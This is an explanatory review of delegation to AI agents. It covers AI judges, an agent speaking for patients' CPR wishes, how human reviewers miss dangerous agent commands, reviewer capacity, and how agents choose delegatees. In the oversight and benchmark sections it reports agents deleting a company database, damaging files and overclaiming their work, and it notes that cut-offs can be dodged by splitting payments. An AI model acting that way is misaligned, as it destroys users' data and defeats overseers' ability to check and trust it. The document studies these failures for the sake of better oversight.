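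Under contract-first decomposition, the delegator keeps splitting a subjective task until someone can check every part. But whether a person likes something often depends on how the parts go together. Suppose the bakery's owner would rate four possible logos out of 10 as follows:

| | Script lettering | Plain lettering |
|---|---|---|
| Warm colours | 3 | 9 |
| Cool colours | 8 | 1 |

One agent chooses the colours and another chooses the lettering, and each is contracted to deliver the option with the higher average rating. Warm colours average 6 and cool ones 4.5, while script averages 5.5 and plain lettering 5. Both agents therefore fulfil their contracts by delivering warm colours with script, a combination the owner rates at 3.

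Longer lists of requirements don't solve this. A wedding speech can last under five minutes, mention both families, include a joke and avoid the groom's first marriage, and still bore the guests. It is better to check facts such as the running time and the spelling of names separately, and let one person judge the speech as a whole. The strict reading of contract-first decomposition would rule out this approach, because nobody can check precisely whether a speech is moving.

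### Scoring guides and panels

A scoring guide lists the criteria for a piece of work and the points for each. It is useful when an organisation has to treat many people alike, as a school does when it grades essays. Somebody still has to choose the weights. Suppose one essay scores 9 for argument and 5 for style, and another scores 6 and 9. If argument counts for 70% of the grade, the first essay wins by 7.8 to 6.9. If argument counts for 40%, the second wins by 7.8 to 6.6. With a guide, the school can make this choice once, before anyone knows which students will benefit. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people can still disagree about subjective work even with a precise guide.

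Averaging a panel's marks can even out accidental differences between examiners. If each examiner's marks have a standard deviation of 8 points around the panel's long-run average, the mean of four independent examiners has a standard deviation of 4. Averaging is less useful when the examiners want different things. If two give an essay 80 for its originality and two give it 40 for its poor structure, the average of 60 is a grade none of them would defend. Adding examiners won't help until the school decides what it wants essays to achieve.

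If a logo is meant to please its owner, she should judge whether it succeeds. A panel of designers can warn her that the lettering looks dated, but they can't decide for her whether she likes it.

### How far can an AI judge stand in for a person?

An AI judge can grade thousands of essays for the price of a few hours of a teacher's time, so schools and companies will want to know how often it agrees with people. A raw percentage can mislead. Suppose a judge and a teacher each pass 70% of essays and agree on 80% of them. If they had passed essays at random, they would still have agreed on 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

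κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ is 0.52, which means the agreement achieves about half of the possible improvement on chance. It is also useful to compare the judge with a second teacher. If two teachers also agree on 80% of essays, the judge agrees with a teacher as often as a colleague would. The school should still read the essays on which the judge and the teacher differ, because AI judges can share a bias. Goel and colleagues, for instance, found that AI judges favoured answers that resembled their own.

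For matters of taste, a judge's agreement with people in general is of little use, since the person delegating may have unusual taste. A shop owner who needs a logo could test the judge by picking her favorite from each of 20 pairs before seeing its picks. If it matches 17 of hers, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of agreement with her is 62% to 97%. That is good enough for discarding the weakest of 40 drafts, but not for choosing the logo that goes on her sign.

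### Disputes about taste

When the owner (the delegator) and the designer (the delegatee) disagree, a panel can establish whether the designer followed the brief and delivered the agreed number of drafts, but not whether the owner likes the result. If her word is final, she can reject good work to avoid paying for it. Tomašev and colleagues list false reports of failure among the threats to markets for agents, because a delegator could use them to ruin a competitor's reputation. Such reports are especially hard to expose in subjective work, because nobody can prove that a delegator who claims to dislike the result is lying.

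If the panel decided matters of taste, however, the owner might have to pay in full for a logo she will never use. A fee for each round avoids both problems fairly well. She can reject the logo but still has to pay the fees, and the panel only has to rule on matters of fact.

### Do people distrust AI with subjective tasks?

The best-known research on this question predates today's language models. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarised six experiments with over 56,000 participants. In one, they advertised advice from either a person or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the ad for a human adviser and 0.5% on the ad for an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were nearly equal, at 1.8% and 1.6%.

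Describing a task as objective made people more willing to use an algorithm. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Boston University's summary of the research, reports that an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice drew more clicks when it claimed that quantifiable data are the best way to choose whom to date than when it was neutral. In another experiment, participants received an algorithm's prediction of a stock index. Those who had read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators scored 0.41 on Castelo and colleagues' measure of reliance, compared with 0.22 for those who had read that feelings drive prices. The gap almost disappeared when participants also read that algorithms can make art and recognise emotions.

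The future value of a stock index is a matter of fact however the task is described, and calling dating quantitative doesn't change whose preferences decide whether a date went well. These experiments show how people react to tasks that seem subjective, which is useful to a marketer but may mislead someone deciding whether to delegate.

Even then, people did not always avoid algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement for various estimates and forecasts. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) noted that millions of Americans used dating websites that find partners by algorithm.

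A recent experiment found no clear aversion to answers from AI. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), 349 people in the UK judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned £0.50 for each accurate judgement. Some were told that economists had written the answers, some that AI chatbots had, and the rest were told nothing about the source. Each participant's score was the number of answers they judged correct minus the number they judged incorrect, so it ran from −5 to 5. On the "subjective" questions, answers attributed to economists scored only 0.26 higher than those attributed to chatbots, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, each of these questions had a correct answer on which at least 70% of academic economists agreed. The experiment therefore concerns expert judgement, and people might still prefer a human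 adviser on matters of taste. Antoniou also cites a 2024 study by Schaap and colleagues that found little evidence of aversion in finance or dating.

AI agents also delegate, so their attitudes matter too. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight language models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. Nearly all the tasks came from Castelo and colleagues' research. Every model trusted the human more on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. When Bo and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5, the average gap was close to zero, but the models still preferred human experts for subjective tasks.

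These ratings are a poor guide to what a model will do. When the older models saw both parties' past predictions and had to bet on one, they tended to choose the algorithm, often even when it had the worse record. The newer models mostly bet on whichever had the better record.

### An AI agent that speaks for a patient

Some decisions are both highly subjective and impossible to reverse. In advance care planning, people set out the medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) explored whether an AI agent could speak for them. The participants were 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, most of whom had seen serious illness in themselves or someone close to them.

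In four workshops, each participant set up an agent running on GPT-4o. They told it which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. In each, they first decided whether they would want CPR (an attempt to restart the heart), and then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons. Their feedback became part of the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

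Participants said they agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations (87%), but only 56 (75%) matched the choices they had made beforehand. In nine cases, participants agreed with a recommendation that was the opposite of their earlier choice. They may have learned something from the agent's reasons, or well-written prose may have swayed them. Either way, 75% is the better measure of how well the agent predicted their choices.

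The agent's knowledge of each person seems to have added little. Choosing CPR for everyone in the two scenarios with the best outlook, and refusing it for everyone in the other three, would have matched 53 choices. With so few participants, the difference between 53 and 56 could easily be due to chance.

In the discussions that followed, participants imagined four roles for such an agent.

| Role | What appealed to participants | Objections and obstacles |
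|---|---|---|
| Help with the decision | It could ask questions and clarify priorities | A plain yes or no felt too crude, and they wanted more detail about suffering and cost |
| Teaching tool | They could rehearse hard choices and start family conversations | One thought it could not replace a trained professional, and another found it too agreeable |
| Legal proxy | It could defend their wishes if relatives panicked or disagreed | It would need legal recognition, and some would not let a machine decide |
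| Proxy with human sign-off | It could stay neutral while a person took responsibility | It needs someone to sign, and six participants could not name a person they trusted |

Agreement with the recommendations did not determine which role people would accept for the agent. One man agreed with four of the five but insisted that the agent could not make such a painful decision. Another said he could trust only the doctor. One woman preferred the agent to both the doctor and her relatives. She thought the doctor would have to attempt CPR and her relatives might want to keep her alive no matter what.

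### May an agent that predicts well decide?

People who would let the agent decide can point to how often human proxies get it wrong. Sim and colleagues cite research in which proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. One participant's mother wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else. An agent would not panic, could spare a family the guilt of having made the choice, and would be available to people who have nobody else.

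Opponents reply that a correct prediction does not give anyone the authority to decide. A neighbour who knows which car you will buy still has no right to buy it in your name. A patient could meet part of this objection by appointing the agent in advance, as she might appoint her sister. Its authority would then come from her consent rather than its accuracy. Doctors might still not have to obey it. In Singapore, they are not legally required to follow even a human proxy's instructions on resuscitation.

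The patient's consent may also go out of date. Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one stated preference during a single workshop, and several expected their priorities to change with age or when their children grew up. An agent that keeps learning might no longer act as the patient approved, while one that stops learning might act on wishes she no longer has. One participant sensibly said her confidence in the agent would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested it.

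Choosing can also be valuable in itself, because people often form a preference by working through the choice. One participant felt the agent had been training her to plan her care properly, which could not have happened if it had just given her a plan. Another chose CPR in most scenarios, although she knew it rarely works, because she wanted her children to feel they had tried. A prediction based on her tolerance for pain and expense would not account for that reason unless she had a chance to explain it.

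How much these objections matter depends on whether the person can still be asked. If an agent orders a lunch its user likes 90% of the time, and a bad lunch costs her €4, its mistakes cost her 40 cents per lunch on average. That is less than the 50 cents an interruption would cost her, and she can go back to choosing her own lunch tomorrow. There is more reason to ask a conscious patient about CPR, however accurate the agent is, because asking takes a few minutes and the result of a wrong answer may be permanent.

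Once the patient can't answer, either the agent or another person has to guess what she would want, and accuracy becomes a much stronger argument for using the agent. But the agent's 75% accuracy was measured on invented scenarios, so it can't be compared directly with the record of human proxies deciding for real patients. Sim and colleagues favour a compromise in which the agent acts as the patient's advocate, presenting her wishes and reasons, and people make the final decision. This would be particularly useful for a patient with no family, because the doctor or public guardian who decides for her may never have spoken to her, and the agent's record of her reasons could be the best evidence they have.

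## How much checking can people do?

Every rule that sends risky work to a person, such as approving a refund or confirming a deletion, depends on that person noticing the agent's mistakes. A doctor with the final say, for example, protects a patient only if she notices when the agent has misread the patient's wishes. The few measurements available suggest that people who approve many actions in a row miss most of the bad ones.

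### A test with 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Under the expected-loss rule, if a reviewer catches 13.6% of errors instead of all of them, the agent must err about seven times as often for requiring approval to be worthwhile, assuming each review takes the same effort.

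The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where a mistake couldn't hurt them. People might check more carefully if their own database were at risk. Testers who click fast also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which could explain some of the decline. Anthropic also used the results to support its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests. This is weaker evidence of carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which is more revealing. A plan comes up less often than a permission request and explains what the agent intends to do. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the comparison doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger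 in plans.

### Why people miss errors

As an agent improves, people have to read for longer to find each harmful command. If reading a command properly takes 20 seconds and one command in 100 is harmful, a careful reader finds a harmful one about every 33 minutes. If one in 1,000 is harmful, it takes about five and a half hours. People tend to stop looking closely at a system that is usually right, which researchers call complacency.

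In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) written by AI agents. They compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each done at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments per review fell by 22% between people's first and last reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

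Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the study did not measure the quality of the agents' code, so some of the extra approvals may have been justified.

Frequent approval requests also wear people out. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts out of tiredness, habit and time pressure. Others turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions had been approved automatically, which some users accept because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command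 would do, so paying more attention to it would not have helped. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

People who make an effort to check an agent's work may still choose the wrong checks. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

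The agent's answer can also influence the reviewer's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming a view. An accountant who sees the agent's total of €4,180 may find it plausible and move on. If she added up the receipts first, she would get €4,810 and notice that the agent had swapped two digits.

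Sometimes people have no time to judge what an agent is doing. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 cases of failure and found 60 in which nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action, because the agent was too fast or never paused for approval. In another 42, people tried to stop the agent or take over but did not regain control.

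### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does. Like Catalini and colleagues, they expect people to lose skill as they practice less, but they think people will also lose their understanding of what is going on. People are still expected to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they most need that skill and understanding. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983.

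They add that poor oversight could make agents harder to oversee. Developers often use people's approval as a training signal. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and reviewers will then catch even less. They do not claim to have observed this loop.

The paper has no measurements of its own and relies on research from several fields. As evidence of skill loss, it cites an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after they had worked with AI. The study concerns an important skill, but it had no random assignment, so other changes in the doctors' work could have contributed to any loss of skill. The paper also cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that they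 became worse at checking essays.

The evidence for loss of awareness is older. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises 1995 work by Endsley and Kiris, which found that people who only monitor a system notice failures later and need time to reconstruct the situation before they can intervene. These findings make the argument plausible, but testing it properly would mean following people for months as they oversee agents and regularly measuring how well they do the work alone.

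One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while using an agent means granting it authority to act and following a plan already under way. Still, there are signs that people are adapting. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action towards supervising the agent within limits. The data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

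### What happened to review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests merged per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The paper's main estimate of the increase from using AI is smaller, at 1.46-fold.

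The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

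The number of pull requests with a written human comment still rose by about two-thirds because the total grew so much. This was roughly in line with the growth in reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. It looks as if each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and the extra pull requests went to AI reviewers or were approved without comment.

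The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (the revert rate) fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because the rate should have risen if weaker review had let through many obviously broken changes. It can't rule out a slower decline. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious flaw and programmers notice and reverse a fifth of those, for a revert rate of 1%. If weaker review raises the flawed share to 8%, but programmers who know the code less well reverse only an eighth of those changes, the revert rate is still 1%.

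Reverts also lag behind the mistakes they correct. A change reversed in April may date from January, when the company was making fewer changes, so rapid growth keeps the revert rate low. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reversed. But the silent approvals may never have caught much, which would also fit the revert rate. In that case, the company lost little when some changes stopped getting them.

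This evidence comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review.

### How many agents can one person watch?

The number of people or machines that one person can supervise is called their span of control. Robotics researchers use the related term "fan-out", which *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes as the number of robots a person can reasonably supervise at a required level of performance. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone pilots, calculates it as

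fan-out = time between interactions per machine / time each interaction takes.

In pilot studies, taking manual control of a drone took about 38 seconds, including 5 to understand the situation, and replanning its route took about 51. The researchers then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

If a coding agent needs a decision every 20 minutes and each decision takes two minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of ten. But someone with ten agents would have no spare time to catch up when requests arrive in bunches, as they tend to. If requests arrive at random, take varying amounts of time to handle, and keep coming while earlier ones wait, a request waits two minutes on average with five agents, eight minutes with eight agents and 18 minutes with nine.

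The formula can also make poor oversight look efficient. A reviewer who approves everything in 12 seconds appears able to supervise 100 agents. The definition therefore has to include the required level of performance, and an organisation should measure how many errors a reviewer catches before assigning them more agents.

What counts as supervision varies widely. US rules allow one person to fly only one small civil drone at a time without a waiver. Yet *GURU* (2026) reports that one person supervised 100 robots in field studies for DARPA, the US military research agency, although the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

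Software developers now face the same problem. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 16 developers tried a tool for coordinating several coding agents and reported that they could comfortably supervise more sessions at once. But their comfort is a poor guide to how well they can supervise them, since confidence varied little with performance in *Looks Fine to Me*.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often another person reviewed pull requests in open-source AI projects. The rate stayed near 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI, but dropped below 30% for a group the paper calls "fleet operators". That group's rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so agents can't explain the whole gap.

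### Two hundred quick approvals or twenty careful ones?

A reviewer with too little time can look at everything briefly or at a few things closely. The numbers in this example are illustrative. An agent takes 200 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and the reviewer has 100 minutes. She can spend 30 seconds on each action and catch 30% of the harmful ones, which is three a day. Or she can spend five minutes on each of the 20 actions that look riskiest and catch 90% of the harmful ones among them. How well this works depends on the ranking:

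| Share of harmful actions ranked in the top 20 | Caught per day |
|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 0.9 |
| 33% | 3.0 |
| 60% | 5.4 |
| 90% | 8.1 |

If close review catches 90% of the harmful actions it covers and quick approval catches 30% of all harmful actions, close review catches more when the ranking puts over a third of them in the top 20. If quick approval catches only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the top 20 needs to include only about 15% of them. If it catches only 5%, as testers did late in a session, even close review of 20 actions picked at random would catch more. But if quick approval catches 30% and close review catches only half of the harmful actions it covers, perhaps because the reviewer runs the wrong tests, the top 20 has to include 60% of them for close review to do as well.

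The ranking should reflect expected loss, not just the chance of error. The possible loss from an action and whether it can be undone are usually easier to establish than its chance of failure. Anyone who knows the cut-off can stay below it, for example by splitting a €5,000 payment into fifty payments of €100.

The reviewer could spend another 25 minutes a day checking five of the remaining 180 actions at random. If four of the 180 are harmful each day, she will find about two in a month of 20 working days. That is enough to show that the ranking misses harmful actions, but she still needs to review irreversible actions beforehand.

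### Remedies for weak review

The best way to stop the agent's answer from shaping a reviewer's judgement is to ask for the judgement before showing the answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) as evidence that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI, although people tended to dislike them. The reviewer has to repeat some of the agent's work, but a rough expectation is often enough. For example, a reviewer who has written down that they expect about 40 duplicate customer records will notice if the agent proposes to delete 4,000.

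Planted errors show whether a reviewer is still paying attention. Airport security has long tested screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. A few planted errors aren't enough to measure one person's catch rate precisely, since someone who catches six out of ten may have a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Measuring reviewers this way is also workplace surveillance.

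*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum workload for reviewers, based on the share of planted errors they catch and other measures such as approvals per hour. Above that maximum, the system would have to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The proposal comes without test results, but it addresses what went wrong at the company He and colleagues studied, where nothing limited the number of changes to what reviewers could check.

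To preserve skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do some of the work without AI. This can take little extra time. If a task takes an hour by hand and half an hour with an agent, doing one task in ten by hand raises the time for ten tasks from 5 hours to 5.5. The endoscopy research is a reason to try this, but it doesn't establish how much practice is enough.

Automatic checks can take over routine approvals, and they don't get tired. Having a person also review what they let through may add little. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, where users can give a few actions much more attention than the testers gave each prompt.

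### An overseer who only takes the blame

Some overseers have no realistic chance of catching errors. A bank clerk who must approve 400 of an agent's loan decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she also can't see the applicants' files and her manager rewards her for clearing the queue, her approval protects nobody. But because her name is on the decision, the bank can blame her when an applicant complains. She becomes what Fink called a "liability sponge", and the bank has less reason to improve the agent.

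*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that legal accountability is already under strain when one person oversees one agent, and that the strain becomes acute when one person answers for many. None of this shows how often organisations appoint overseers mainly to take the blame, but it does suggest what to look for when someone is said to oversee an agent. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to have the expertise to judge the work, no stake in approving it, and no targets that reward volume. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that they need the authority to stop the agent, withdraw its access and reverse its actions.

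Planting errors would be an easy way to find out whether someone oversees in name only. If the clerk catches 2 out of 20, the bank knows that her approval means little and would find it hard to blame her for missing the next real error. That gives the bank a reason not to run the test, so a regulator that wants oversight to work may have to require it.

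## Do people and AI agents delegate by these properties?

Even when a company tells people to match their oversight to the task, they may go by habit or by how they feel about AI. Surveys record what delegators say they would do and logs record what they did, but neither shows what would have been wise. For example, someone might say he would never let an agent delete files, then approve a deletion without reading the request, and lose nothing because he didn't need the files.

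### What people say they would delegate

In 2019, before today's language models, Lubars and Tan published a survey based on their four factors. They compiled 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to planning cancer treatment, and recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person rated one task and chose how much of it AI should do, from 1 (the person works alone) to 4 (the AI works alone). Half of the participants imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else to do it.

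The 992 usable responses showed little preference for full automation. The most common choice was 2, meaning that a person leads and the AI assists. No task averaged 3.5 or more, the level that Lubars and Tan count as an overall preference for full automation. The table shows how some of the ratings correlated with willingness to delegate.

| Rating | Own task | Someone else's task |
|---|---|---|
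| The AI can do the task reliably | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| The AI's actions would fit the person's values | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The task needs social skills | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| The task needs creativity | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Failure would do serious harm | Not significant | −0.11 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that a rating accounts for. Confidence in the AI's ability accounts for 27% of the variation in the first group and 35% in the second. The severity of failure accounts for about 1% in the second group, and its correlation was not significant after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they ran. Their other two measures of risk, uncertainty and the need for someone to answer for mistakes, were also not significant after the correction.

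The survey probably exaggerates the difference between trust and risk, because saying that you trust an AI to do a task reliably is close to saying that you would let it do the task. Severity may also matter. Respondents gave AI a larger role in diagnosing flu (2.4) than cancer (2.0), and in explaining flu to a patient (2.2) than cancer (1.4). But only about five people rated each task, so the difference for diagnosis amounts to two people choosing one step lower.

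People who rated the same task hardly agreed. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.06 for their own tasks and 0.17 for someone else's. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the tasks they disagreed about most, so the average rating for tasks like these may reflect almost nobody's view.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* is a larger and more recent study. In the first five months of 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks from their own jobs on a scale from 1 to 5 for how much they wanted an AI to do the whole task. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, but 4 or higher for only 7.1%. The most common reason for wanting a task automated was to free up time for more valuable work, given in 69% of the favourable responses.

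The workers also rated how much they would need to collaborate with an AI to do each task effectively, and AI experts rated the same tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks and the same level for 26.9%. The paper treats the gap as a preference for human control, but the workers were rating what each task needed, so some may have known more than the experts about what their job involves.

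Interpersonal communication was the main feature of the tasks that workers thought needed the most human involvement, which fits Lubars and Tan's result for social skills. People didn't rate how reversible or verifiable a task was in either study, so the studies can't show how much weight people would give these properties.

### What people do when they have a choice

People's use of AI can differ sharply from what they say they want it for. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude around the end of 2024. Those workers may have lacked a suitable tool or not known what one could do.

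Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded how 73 undergraduates managed the posts and users of a website. Fifty could either click through the pages themselves or ask an AI assistant, and half of those were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Each of the 16 tasks involved reading, creating, updating or deleting records, and the researchers treated these four operations as a rough scale of risk.

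The students did not seem to avoid delegating deletions, the riskiest kind of task. They sent the assistant 0.39 messages per deletion on average, the same as for reading and more than for creating (0.35) or updating (0.25), though the differences between the four kinds of task were not statistically significant. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation, and some students hardly used the assistant even when told to rely on it.

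Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, partly because a count of messages doesn't show whether students used the assistant carefully or casually. A careful student who asks which post the assistant is about to delete, and then confirms, sends extra messages. Students also lose nothing by deleting a post in an experiment. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on users to avoid delegating destructive operations. Dizon and colleagues recommend that confirmations and undo functions be at least as strong when an agent acts as when a person clicks.

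For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 individual actions by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

This might mean that people keep irreversible work for themselves. It might also be because nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where many steps are easy to undo no matter who takes them. Testing these explanations would require comparing the actions people delegate with the ones they keep. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could also be much higher than 0.8%, because a task can involve many actions. If irreversible actions were spread randomly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

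Claude also scored the actions for risk and for how independently the agent was working. Few kinds of action scored high on both, but risky actions were rare overall. If 5% of actions are risky and agents work very independently on 20% of actions, the overlap will be only 1% even if delegators ignore risk.

People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, the opposite of what one might recommend. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

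In Anthropic's data, experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions in advance than new users do, and interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns for new users to about 9% for experienced ones. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

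Someone who runs 750 sessions in five months is an unusually heavy user and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Claude Code also required approval for every action by default then, so some people may have been changing a setting that never suited them. More importantly, the figures are broken down by users' experience rather than by task, so they don't show whether experienced users turn approval back on before the agent does something irreversible.

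### How AI agents choose a delegatee

There is even less evidence about AI delegators. No published experiment seems to vary only a task's stakes or reversibility and measure whether an agent picks a different delegatee, writes fuller instructions or checks the work more closely. Existing studies test related skills.

As with the students, whether AI agents delegate at all depends heavily on which model is delegating. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewed collections of files without being told whether to use other agents as helpers. GLM-5.3 delegated in 74 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 61 and Claude Opus 5 in none. Grok 4.6 delegated in only five, all of them reviews of proofs.

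*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models delegate to suitable peers. Each of 11 models worked on tasks and could hand parts of them to the others. When the models knew only one another's names, 14.2% of delegations went to the model with the best record on the skill involved, compared with the 10% expected from choosing at random among the other ten. The share rose to 29.5% when models could look up the others' records during the task, but only to 20.8% when the same information was in their instructions from the start.

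Better choices did not measurably change the quality of the finished work. This is less surprising given how rarely the models delegated. Without information about the other models, they did so between 0.02 and 0.41 times per task, depending on the benchmark. The measure is also strict, since some of the records cover as few as 11 tasks and choosing a cheaper model with a slightly worse record may be sensible.

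Models also chose delegatees from their own company 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as they would have by chance. This could be a problem when an agent chooses a reviewer, because models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes.

*SwarmBench* (2026) uses a language model to score how well an agent splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Mathematical tasks were the hardest to split. None of the three scores measures whether the agent responds to the stakes of a task.

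AI agents also sometimes give poor instructions when they delegate. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) compared models that delegated work when answering questions with models that used search tools themselves. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy. When a question depended on facts newer than the delegating model's training data, delegation could reduce accuracy substantially, while the same model did much better using the tools directly. One recurring cause was that the delegating model distorted the question. For example, a model that doesn't know a company has changed its name might tell another agent to search for the old one. When a question may depend on newer facts, a model should pass on the user's own wording or do the search itself.

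### Do AI agents ask when more is at stake?

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment, though it tests whether an agent asks its user before acting, not how it treats a delegatee. Ten models read short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the agent would move an image to the Trash or delete it permanently. The table shows how much each change affected the models' choices.

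| Change in the scenario | Change in how often models chose to act (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user did not ask for this action | −78 to −100 |
| Nobody can undo the action | −17 to −63 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65 |
| Other people will see the result | +2 to −17 |

All ten models acted more cautiously when an action was irreversible, but their response to stakes varied widely. Visibility hardly affected what they did, although it may be one reason the students in *Assistant or Actor?* objected to an email they had not reviewed. The results for stakes and reversibility are only a rough guide, because 13 of the 24 pairs used to test them also differed in some other way. In the remaining pairs, higher stakes made Claude Opus 4.8 act 100 percentage points less often and GPT-5.6 Sol only 12.

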